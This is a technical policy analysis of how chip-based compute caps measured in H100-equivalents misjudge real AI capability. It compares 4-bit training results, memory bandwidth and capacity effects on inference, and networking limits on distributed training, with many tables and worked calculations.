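None of these models trained entirely in 4 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of their 8-billion-weight model, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged, meaning the loss began to rise. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model also diverged when every linear layer used FP4. The successful runs needed other measures too, such as rounding some numbers at random. If a chip always rounded 2.25 down to 2, the errors would add up, so it rounds to 2 three-quarters of the time and to 3 the rest, which averages 2.25.

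The 12-billion-weight model did about as well as its 8-bit counterpart on most tests. It scored 62.58% against 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but 56.7% against 59.5% on coding, a gap Nvidia suspects may be noise. The experiment showed that 4-bit training can be accurate, but not how much time it would save, because the experiment only simulated 4-bit numbers on 16-bit arithmetic, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Nvidia's later Nemotron 3 models used real 4-bit arithmetic.

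Two of these models are much larger. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end, 7% of the updates to its weights were exactly zero, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) attributes many of these to 4-bit rounding of very small values. The other, Ultra, has 550 billion weights. Nvidia copied it after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The 0.4% in the table comes from comparing these copies with the main run. This is weaker evidence than a full BF16 run would provide, because each copy started from weights produced by 4-bit training.

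Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because the engineers had moved one step from 32 bits to 16, and moving it back solved the problem. Sixteen bits were too few for that step, although 4 were enough for most of the multiplications. The second, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 didn't prevent it, which suggests that the 4-bit format didn't cause it, or at least not in a way that longer numbers could undo.

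Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the usual formula of six operations per active weight per token. The largest training runs are approaching 10²⁷, about 150 times as much. It is unknown whether 4-bit training works equally well at that size, although *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* found that the loss gap shrank as models grew.

#### Converting a loss gap into operations

Even a loss gap under 1% can take a lot of extra training to close. Wang and colleagues counted how many steps each version of their model needed to reach a set loss. Plain MXFP4 needed 20% more steps than BF16, although its loss at the end of the test was only 0.4% higher. A correction that stopped weights from switching back and forth between neighbouring values cut the extra steps to 5%. Loss falls more slowly later in a long run, so closing the same percentage gap then would probably take even more training.

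If a 4-bit run needs 5% more steps than a 16-bit one, each 4-bit operation is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of a 16-bit operation. At 20% more steps, it is worth 0.83. A regulator would want this exchange rate, but these figures are rough. Wang and colleagues checked the loss only every 768 steps, or about 5% of the run, so the true overhead of their best method could be from almost nothing to about 10%. Their test was also very short. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, more than 70 times the length of Wang and colleagues' test.

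### What weighting by bit length gets wrong

Weighting operations by bit length suits the H100, which is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, but it does not suit Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. By Nvidia's figures, 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as BF16 on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300, while 6-bit arithmetic is no faster than 8-bit on either. The relative speed of an operation depends on how the designer divides up the chip. Two formats of the same length can also need different circuits. Of the 8-bit formats, E4M3 requires 16 one-digit products for a multiplication and E5M2 only 9.

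The ratio is further off for training value. BIS applies TPP only to chips, but suppose a permit law used the same weights for training runs. If 85% of a run's 10²⁶ operations were in 4 bits and the rest in 16, the run would count as

10²⁶ × (0.85 × 4/16 + 0.15) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

Based on the results of Wang and colleagues, a 4-bit operation should count as 0.83 to 0.95 of a 16-bit one, but TPP counts it as 0.25. Under TPP, a developer who trained a model mostly in 4-bit operations would surrender about a third of the permits needed to train it entirely in 16 bits, and the model would be almost as good. The threshold laws count all operations equally, which seems closer to the truth for capping the training of capable models.

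Weighting would also make a run harder to meter, because the regulator would have to know the format of every operation. Developers mix formats within a layer and change them partway through a run. Dory's developers, for instance, trained it in 4 bits for about 4.5 trillion tokens and planned to continue in BF16 up to 6 trillion.

TPP can overrate or underrate a chip. It rates the B300 at 3.4 H100e, which is too high for a company that trains in 16 bits, because the chip matches only 2.3 H100s in that format. If the company switched to 4 bits and got only the 20% speed-up reported for Dory, the chip would match about 2.7 H100s working in 16 bits, still less than its rating. But if a company could move nearly all its work from 8 bits to 4 without losing quality, the B300 would become almost three times as useful, and 3.4 would be far too low.

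### Hopper and Blackwell compared

A lot can depend on the number format in export policy. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compares the Hopper and Blackwell generations of chips twice. Blackwell chips run in 8 bits in one comparison and 4 bits in the other, while Hopper chips run in 8 bits in both.

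| | Blackwell in 8 bits | Blackwell in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a GB300 relative to an H200 | 2.5 times | 7.6 times |
| Training compute per dollar from H200 clusters, relative to B300 clusters | 70% | 20% |
| American lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026, without exports or smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |

An earlier report from the same think tank used TPP and put the American lead at 31 times. All three estimates cover roughly the same chips. If the United States and China were negotiating national caps in H100-equivalents, each would have a strong reason to argue for the format that made its own stock look smaller.

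Khan and colleagues generally preferred the 8-bit comparison. In December 2025 they knew of no leading company that used Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train large models, and industry experts told them it was an open question whether anyone would succeed in doing so. They also noted that Hopper chips can store a model's weights in 4 bits and do the arithmetic in 8, which gives part of the benefit. Nvidia had advertised the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference, but a factor of two in that claim came from comparing 4-bit arithmetic with 8-bit.

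The Nemotron 3 runs have since shown that a large model can train on real 4-bit arithmetic. They don't show that companies get close to the threefold speed-up over 8 bits that the GB300's data sheet implies, so the 8-bit column is probably still the better estimate of training speed.

### A fixed format with a published correction

A regulator could rate every chip by its dense 8-bit speed and publish a correction for 4-bit arithmetic. Most chips get the same rating at 16 and 8 bits, and data sheets show the exceptions before a chip goes on sale. New formats have also spread slowly enough to plan for. Earlier ones took three to four years to spread, according to an Epoch AI chart reproduced by the Institute for Progress.

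The correction would multiply a chip's 8-bit rating by

f = v / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of 8-bit running time that can move to 4 bits, k is how many times faster the chip does that work, and v is the value of a 4-bit operation relative to an 8-bit one. Suppose the regulator estimates that s is 50% and v is 0.95. For the B300, k is 3, so f is about 1.43 and the chip's rating rises from 2.3 to 3.2 H100e. For the B200, k is 2, so f is about 1.27 and the rating rises from 2.3 to 2.9, whereas TPP leaves it at 2.3.

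If everyone used the chips in the same way, an error in f would only make the cap somewhat looser or tighter than intended, and the regulator could correct for it by adjusting the number of permits. But s differs between companies, and the right factor for a B300 is about 1.0 when s is 10% and about 2.0 when s is 80%. A company with a high s would get more computing per permit from B300s than from H100s, so it would buy more B300s, perhaps from companies with a low s. As B300s moved to the users who got the most from them, even a factor that was right on average when the regulator set it would soon be too low.

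A published correction factor can account for a number format that engineers already understand, but it can't anticipate new training software or methods. Khan and colleagues note that, only a year before their report, research had put the best number length for training at 7 to 8 bits. A regulator who relied on that research would have seen little reason to correct for 4-bit training. Within two years, Nvidia had trained a 550-billion-weight model mostly in 4 bits.

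Chipmakers could also design around a fixed format. A chip that did 500 trillion operations per second in 8 bits and 15,000 trillion in 4 would count as only 0.25 H100e before correction, and a factor based on ordinary chips would barely change that. Under TPP it would count as 3.8, because TPP uses the highest result across all formats. A regulator with a fixed format could get similar protection by individually rating any chip, such as the B300, whose 4-bit speed was more than, say, twice its 8-bit speed.

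## Memory: equal arithmetic, unequal chips

Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, so each counts as one H100e, but the H200 has more memory and faster access to it. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can move 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second between its memory and its arithmetic units, while the H200 has 141 GB and can move 4.8 TB a second. The H200's owner therefore gets 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth for the same permit.

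How much this helps with inference depends on the test. *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, a comparison by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a Meta model with 70 billion weights, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Nvidia's own results come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and use the older Llama 2 70B.

| Test | Conditions | H200's gain per chip |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 38 tokens per second for each user | 79% |
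| SemiAnalysis | 58 tokens per second for each user | 115% |
| SemiAnalysis | 78 tokens per second for each user | 112% |
| Nvidia, MLPerf | Both chips at 700 watts | up to 28% |
| Nvidia, MLPerf | H200 at 1,000 watts with special cooling | 43–45% |

Nvidia explains that the H200 had enough memory in the MLPerf test for its arithmetic speed to become the limit. Nvidia also advertises a 90% gain on Llama 2 70B, but in that comparison the H100 handles 8 requests at once and the H200 handles 32. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results* lists later MLPerf figures that put the gain at 50% to 76%, though they come from machines with different numbers of chips. An H200 is therefore worth between 1.3 and 2.2 H100s for these models, although the H100e rating counts it as exactly one.

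### The roofline model

A chip can't multiply a number until the number has arrived from memory. Engineers use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory will limit a program:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and I × memory bandwidth

Here I is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves from memory. Suppose a program on an H100 does 100 operations per byte in 16-bit arithmetic. The memory can supply data for 100 × 3.35 trillion = 335 trillion operations per second, so the chip runs at about a third of its 989 trillion peak. At 400 operations per byte, the memory could supply data for 1,340 trillion operations per second, which is more than the chip can do, so its peak becomes the limit.

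The two limits meet at 989 / 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte, a figure that *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) also gives. Engineers call this the ridge point. A program that does fewer operations per byte is memory-bound, and one that does more is compute-bound.

In 8-bit arithmetic, the ridge point is about 591 for the H100, 412 for the H200 and 74 for the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, at 4.0 TB a second. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer StepFun, also gives 74 for the H20, and gives 591 for the H800, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

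### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model responds to a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Both phases take about two operations per weight for each token, but they differ in how often the chip has to fetch the weights from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte. When the chip reads a 2,000-token prompt, it can fetch each weight once and use it for all 2,000 tokens, for an arithmetic intensity of about 4,000. Writing for one user requires fetching every weight again for each token, so the intensity is only 2. At that intensity, an H100 does 6.7 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of its 8-bit peak.

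The top speed of decode for a single user is therefore the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, which gives these ceilings:

- H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second
- H200: 4,800 / 70 ≈ 69 tokens per second

The H20's ceiling is 19% above the H100's. Before the H20 went into mass production, SemiAnalysis estimated that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also puts the H20's advantage in peak tokens per second at 20%. Those figures are close to the difference in bandwidth, so they should hold only for memory-bound work, which doesn't include prefill. The table gives the shortest possible times for one user who sends a 2,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer.

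| Seconds | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Decode | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Total | 10.6 | 9.7 | 7.4 |

Real chips fall short of these ceilings, sometimes by a lot. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decode on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. With a model this small, the H100 has so little to read for each token that fixed delays probably take up most of the time. A 70-billion-weight model should come closer to the ceiling.

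Other measurements show that peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to decode speed. In *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), Intel's Gaudi 2 generated text about as fast as an H100 despite a much lower peak speed. Switching the H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles its peak speed, but it sped up decode by less than 25% in the same test.

### Serving many users at once

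Companies rarely run a large model for one user at a time. If a chip serves B users together, it can fetch each weight once and use it for B tokens, which raises the arithmetic intensity to 2 × B. Total output grows in proportion to B until the chip reaches its ridge point. After that, arithmetic limits output to the chip's peak speed divided by 140 billion operations per token.

| Users at once | H100 (total tokens per second) | H20 | H200 |
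|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 69 |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 | 2,190 |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 | 4,390 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20's throughput stops rising at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. With 300 users, the H100 and H200 are equally fast, as their ratings imply. These figures count only the model's weights, but each user also adds data.

As a model works through a conversation, it stores its results from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. This stored context, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation. The chip has to read the cache for every new token, and one user's cache is no use to another, so serving more users doesn't raise the arithmetic intensity of this part of the work.

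That intensity depends on the design of the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to earlier ones. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* puts it at about 1 operation per byte for the standard design. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* gives 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3 MoE and 512 for DeepSeek-V3, both with 8-bit storage. Qwen3's attention is therefore memory-bound on both the H800 and the H20, while DeepSeek-V3's is close to the H800's ridge point and far above the H20's.

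Which chip is cheaper can therefore depend on the model. StepFun calculated the cost of attention per million tokens, assuming rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 an hour for an H20.

| Model and length of context | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 8,000 tokens | $0.054 | $0.128 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32,000 tokens | $0.197 | $0.460 |
| Qwen3 MoE, 8,000 tokens | $0.135 | $0.054 |
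| Qwen3 MoE, 32,000 tokens | $0.527 | $0.185 |

These theoretical costs assume perfect use of the hardware, and StepFun published them to promote its own model. Still, the reversal is too large for small errors to explain, and it means that no single correction for memory could be right for every model.

Developers can also adapt a model to the chips they have. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) modified a DeepSeek model to run its attention in either of two ways, one with more arithmetic and the other with a lower arithmetic intensity. On eight chips of a later H20 version, the low-intensity method produced 22% to 35% more output with the same number of users. The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight tests, but nearly doubled its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

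### Memory capacity

A chip also needs enough memory for the model's weights and every user's stored context. A model with 70 GB of weights leaves 10 GB for context on an H100 (80 GB), 26 GB on an H20 (96 GB) and 71 GB on an H200 (141 GB). The H200 has less than twice the H100's memory but about seven times as much room for context.

Suppose each user's stored context takes up 1 GB. This is close to StepFun's figure for Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, at a length of 8,000 tokens. An H100 that holds all 70 GB of the model's weights can then serve 10 users. Each step takes 24 milliseconds, the time needed to read all 80 GB of the chip's memory, and produces 10 tokens, one per user. That is about 420 tokens per second. If the operator splits the model across two H100s, each chip holds only 35 GB of weights and the pair has room for 90 users.

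| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, model on one chip | 10 | 26 | 71 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 420 | 1,080 | 2,420 |
| Users, model split across two chips | 90 | 122 | 212 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,880 | 2,110 | 3,610 |

These figures are upper limits that leave out the arithmetic for attention and the time the two chips spend exchanging data. A single H200 produces almost six times as much as a single H100. Splitting the model reduces the gap to a factor of 1.9, within the range SemiAnalysis measured. The Institute for Progress gives the same explanation for Nvidia's advertised gain on Llama 2 70B, which is that the weights fill most of an H100 and leave little room to serve users in parallel.

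The H100's 10 users are also far fewer than the 300 needed to reach its full arithmetic speed, so most of the capacity its permit covers is idle during decode.

Memory capacity matters more for larger models, because they may not fit on the eight chips that an AI server usually holds. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 GB in an 8-bit format. Eight H100s have only 640 GB, while eight H20s have 768 GB and eight H200s have 1.1 TB, according to Lenovo Press's description of such a server. An operator would need 16 permits for two servers of H100s, but only 8 for one server of H200s and 1.2 for one of H20s. The H20 server could run the model, though it would process prompts slowly.

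An operator short of memory can shrink the model. Storing DeepSeek-V3's weights at 4 bits each would roughly halve their size and let them fit on eight H100s. In an MLPerf entry, Nvidia set some of Llama 2 70B's weights to zero in a regular pattern that its chips can skip, which made the model 37% smaller. The model and its stored context then fitted on one H100, and throughput rose by 33%, partly because the arithmetic was faster.

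### A cap held as H20s

Suppose a government caps a company's stock at 100,000 H100e. The company could hold 100,000 H100s, with a total memory bandwidth of 335,000 TB a second. An H100's peak arithmetic speed is 989 / 148 ≈ 6.68 times an H20's, so the company could instead hold about 668,000 H20s with the same total peak speed. The H20s would have eight times as much memory in total and eight times the bandwidth, at 2.67 million TB a second.

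For each of several chips, the table shows how much memory comes with one permit. The A100 and B100 figures use specifications from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the B100's speed only approximately.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory per H100e (GB) | Bandwidth per H100e (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B100 | 1.8 | 105 | 4.4 |
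| A100 | 0.32 | 250 | 6.3 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 640 | 26.7 |

Under the roofline model, a chip with more bandwidth per permit never does less work per permit. For each H100e, every chip in the table does the same amount of compute-bound work, but the H20 does eight times as much memory-bound work as the H100. A company that expected to do both kinds of work and worried only about permits would therefore always choose H20s.

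The figures for the H100 and H200 come from Nvidia's data sheets, but Nvidia doesn't seem to have published one for the H20. A would-be buyer who asked for it on Nvidia's developer forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*) was told to contact the sales team. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives 96 GB, 4.0 TB a second and 296 trillion operations per second, and StepFun uses the same speed and bandwidth. Meng and Pan list the later version, the H20-3e, at 4.8 TB a second with the same arithmetic speed. With that chip, the company would have more than nine times the H100s' bandwidth.

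But users also pay for the chips. At StepFun's rental prices, and with the H800's price standing in for the H100's, the 668,000 H20s would cost 534,000 dollars an hour and the 100,000 H100s 200,000. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses higher prices of 1.85 dollars for an H20 and 5.28 for an H800, which make the H20 fleet 2.3 times as expensive as the H100 fleet, instead of 2.7 times. The H20s still provide about three times as much bandwidth per dollar as the H100s. If each H100e-hour also needed a 2-dollar permit, an H20 would cost 1.10 dollars an hour and an H100 would cost 4 dollars, which would raise the H20's advantage in bandwidth per dollar from 3.0 to 4.3 times.

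Electricity is a tighter limit. TweakTown puts the H20's power at 400 watts, and the H100 draws up to 700. The H20 fleet would need 267 megawatts for its chips alone, compared with 70 for the H100s. A company with only 70 megawatts could run 175,000 H20s. Those chips would have twice the bandwidth of the H100 fleet and use about 26,000 of the company's 100,000 permits.

The company might not find that many H20s to buy. The Institute for Progress reported in December 2025 that the United States had approved only limited exports of the chip, and that Nvidia's chip generations draw on much of the same supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind. The H20 fleet would need eight times as much of this memory as the H100s. Epoch AI considers its supply the main near-term constraint on Huawei's production, so a Chinese substitute would face the same shortage.

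These limits make the eightfold figure an upper bound for a real company, but a scheme that charges only for arithmetic still gives chipmakers a reason to design chips with less arithmetic and more memory, and memory makers a reason to expand. A second cap, on memory bandwidth, is one possible remedy.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The mismatch would matter less if most AI computing were conventional training, which is usually compute-bound. But models now generate much more text, both for users and during training. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, often generate thousands of tokens, so decode increasingly determines how long inference takes.

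Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollout, is inference. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes recent systems that run rollout and weight updates on separate groups of chips, because rollout is mostly decoding and depends mainly on memory bandwidth, while the updates need fast arithmetic.

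Yan and colleagues measured the difference while training models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights to solve mathematical problems. Per dollar, the H20 was 2.72 times as good as the H800 at rollout, and the H800 was 3.12 times as good as the H20 at updating the weights. They then compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent. The permit column uses the ratings above.

| Cluster | Rental cost per hour | Permits needed (H100e) |
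|---|---|---|
| 32 H800s | $169 | 32 |
| 88 H20s | $163 | 13 |
| 24 H800s and 24 H20s | $171 | 28 |

The mixed cluster finished the work 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the other two, depending on the cluster and the model. It would need fewer permits than the 32 H800s and finish sooner. The H20 cluster would need the fewest permits, but it was slow at updating the weights. Yan and colleagues also report that five H20s, which they treat as theoretically equal to one H800, couldn't match it in training. By the speeds used here, it takes 6.7 H20s to equal an H800, so part of that shortfall is due to the five H20s' lower combined arithmetic speed.

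The experiments used small models, and the balance between rollout and updates may differ in the largest training runs. If rollout takes a large share there too, a cap on training in H100e-hours would have the same weakness as a cap on inference. A developer could move rollout to memory-rich chips, generate more attempts for each permit, and keep its fast chips for the updates.

Chip design has mostly been moving the other way. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* cites research finding that arithmetic speeds have grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. If that continued, bandwidth per H100e would fall by almost half every two years, and a fixed cap would gradually become stricter for generating text. The trend isn't steady, though: bandwidth per H100e fell from 6.3 TB a second on the A100 to 3.35 on the H100, then rose to 4.8 on the H200 before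 slipping to 4.4 on the B100. A newer chip can also have less bandwidth than an older one. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the H200 has 20% more than the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed to sell in China, although the B30A is slightly faster at 8-bit arithmetic and much faster at 4-bit.

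## Networking: when chips add up to less than their sum

A company with 10,000 H100s needs 10,000 permits, whether it links the chips in one building or spreads them over a thousand buildings. The two fleets are about equally useful for work that fits on a single server, such as answering questions with a fairly small model. The linked fleet is better for training one large model, because the chips have to keep exchanging data and can't do arithmetic while they wait for it. Even within a single cluster of 512 GPUs, running a job on randomly chosen servers can make it two to three times slower because the traffic congests the network, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

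### Links within and between servers

The eight chips in a typical AI server exchange data over very fast, short links. Nvidia's version, NVLink, also joins 72 chips in its rack-scale systems. Servers and racks exchange data over a slower network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet. The speeds below come from SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements*, which lists what suppliers must provide to rent out chips on the company's marketplace.

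| Link | What it connects | Bandwidth per chip, one way (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 or H200 | Chips in a server | about 375 |
| NVLink, B200 or B300 | Chips in a server | about 750 |
| InfiniBand, H100, H200 or B200 | Servers | 50 |
| InfiniBand, B300 | Servers | 100 |

The NVLink figures are measured speeds. Nvidia rates the H100's links at 450 GB/s one way, and the H800's links are slower. An H100 can send data about eight times as fast to a chip in its own server as to one in another server. Home internet is thousands of times slower than the connection between servers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical upload speed at 60 megabits a second, or 0.0075 GB/s.

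SF Compute tests a new cluster's network for one to five days before accepting the cluster, so its customers know what links come with their chips. A chip's H100e rating does not depend on its links.

### Three ways to split a training run

Developers can split a training run by data. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, the set of text used for one update. The groups then average their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. This averaging happens once per update, and the amount of data the groups exchange depends on the size of the model.

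Splitting by layer, or pipeline parallelism, puts the model's early layers on some chips and its later layers on others. Each group passes only its results to the next. In a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each layer might pass on 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, processing 1,000 tokens sends about 33 megabytes across each boundary between groups, counting the forward and backward passes. The drawback is that later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. With P groups and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share is (P − 1)/(m + P − 1). Four groups and 12 pieces give 3/15, or 20%, within the 15–25% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for four groups.

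Tensor parallelism splits the work within each layer, so several chips share each multiplication. They must combine their results before continuing, usually four times per layer. If eight chips share the same 70-billion-weight model, each sends about 9 GB for every 1,000 tokens, some 280 times the traffic across a pipeline boundary. The arithmetic takes about 0.11 seconds on H100s running at half their peak. Sending the data takes 0.02 seconds at 450 GB/s but 0.18 seconds at 50 GB/s, so developers generally keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack.

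Large runs combine all three. *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, from the cloud company Nebius, describes training a 340-billion-weight model on 128 chips. Eight chips share each layer, four such groups hold one copy of the model, and there are four copies.

### Averaging 140 GB of gradients

Suppose many chips train a 70-billion-weight model, each on a different share of the data, with 16-bit gradients. Each chip has 140 GB of gradients to average with the others'. A common method is the ring all-reduce, in which each chip sends data only to the next chip in a ring.

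Each of the N chips divides its gradients into N pieces. The chips first pass pieces around the ring, adding their own values as they go, until each chip has the complete sum for one piece. They then pass the finished sums around in the same way. Each trip takes N − 1 steps, so for gradients of size S and links of bandwidth B,

time = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S / B

With many chips, (N − 1)/N is close to 1, so each chip sends about 280 GB. That takes 5.6 seconds at 50 GB/s and 0.6 seconds at 450 GB/s. The formula leaves out the short delay at each step, which adds up in a very large ring. It also leaves out memory limits. An H100 has too little memory for the whole model, so in practice each chip would store a slice and fetch the rest when needed, which creates at least as much traffic.

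Developers can avoid much of the delay by overlapping communication with computation. Training calculates gradients from the last layer back to the first, so the chips can send the later layers' gradients while they calculate the rest. With perfect overlap, an update takes the computing time or the communication time, whichever is longer, instead of the sum of the two.

The table shows the time per update for a batch of 16 million tokens, on H100s that run at half their peak while computing.

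| Chips | Computing alone (seconds) | 50 GB/s, no overlap | 50 GB/s, perfect overlap | 450 GB/s, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 2,000 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4,000 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

At 450 GB/s, the exchange always takes less time than the computing, so it adds no time if the two overlap perfectly. At 50 GB/s, 10,000 chips finish an update no sooner than about 2,400 would. The other 7,600 don't speed up this run, but each still needs a permit. A larger batch would keep them busy, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that returns diminish sharply beyond a certain batch size.

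Real clusters do better than this because developers combine the three ways of splitting. In the layout Nebius describes, each chip holds only 1/32 of the model and so has only 1/32 of the gradients to average.

### Utilisation in large runs

Measured utilisation doesn't fall steadily as clusters grow. Most of these results come from a comparison in *Democratizing AI* (2025), and the 340-billion-weight run is Nvidia's own test.

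| Chips | Model | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 AMD MI250X | 1 trillion weights | 32% |
| Up to 2,048 AMD MI250X | FORGE, a language model | 28% |
| 3,072 Nvidia A100 | 1 trillion weights | 52% |
| 3,072 Nvidia GPUs | 340 billion weights | 51% |
| 12,288 Nvidia A100 | 175 billion weights | 55% |

The chips, models and software all differ, which hides the effect of cluster size. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues isolated that effect better in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) by training models of up to 70 billion weights on up to 2,048 H100s. Each extra chip soon added less speed than the one before, even when the researchers chose the best way to split the work.

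Faster chips can also spend more of their time waiting. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports steady utilisation of 21% on B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s in 16-bit terms. An H100 at 51% would do about 500 trillion, even though a B300 counts as at least 2.3 H100e. The network is probably only part of the reason, since software and model design also affect utilisation.

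*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates that as three-month training runs grow, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain somewhere between 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching the lower figure in three months would take about 325,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for efficient training at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with existing technology.

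This error is less worrying for a regulator than the memory error. Poor links make a fleet do less computing than it is rated for, so the cap is stricter than it looks. But a company with one well-connected cluster gets more training out of each permit than a company with scattered chips, so it can pay more for permits. Trade would therefore tend to move permits to the clusters best suited to training a single large model.

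### Racks of 72 chips

Joining 72 chips with NVLink lets developers split layers across more chips without using the slower network. Larger runs still have to use the network between racks, but they can lose little speed. When Nvidia trained DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 racks, it reports that each chip kept 97% to 98.5% of its speed, depending on the software, as the run grew from 256 to 1,024 chips. In one case, six months of software improvements mattered far more than cluster size, making training on 256 chips almost ten times as fast.

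Other gains have little to do with the links between chips. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes an industry benchmark in which GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks. Both kinds of rack join 72 chips, and Nvidia attributes the speedup to faster 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit.

For inference, a rack can spread a model's weights over more chips than a single server can. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 51 GB per chip on eight chips but less than 6 GB on 72. Each chip then reads a ninth as much for every token, so the ceiling on decode speed for one user could rise up to ninefold, though exchanging results after each layer would reduce that gain. Nine separate servers of eight B300s would need about as many permits as the rack, but they could split the model this finely only by using the slower network between servers.

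### Training across distant sites

A large company can connect its data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables and split a training run between them, with each centre processing different data, so that only gradients cross the long links. Nvidia tested this with a 340-billion-weight model, dividing the work between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. Utilisation fell only from 51% to 49%.

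Epoch AI analyses a much larger hypothetical case, in which 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of cable train a model with 72 trillion weights. Each update would take about five seconds of computing and less than a quarter of a second of communication, so communication would slow the run by at most 5%. The network would cost about 410 million dollars, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

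The leading developers already train models across multiple clusters to some extent. *Multicluster training*, a set of research notes, cites Google's statement that it trained Gemini across multiple sites and OpenAI's confirmation that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Neither company has published the size of its model. Epoch AI describes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 as near one another.

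#### Communicating less often

Groups that rely on the internet can't exchange gradients after every update. Epoch AI calculates that at 60 megabits a second, each update of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 updates before the sites combine their total changes, which cuts the traffic a hundredfold.

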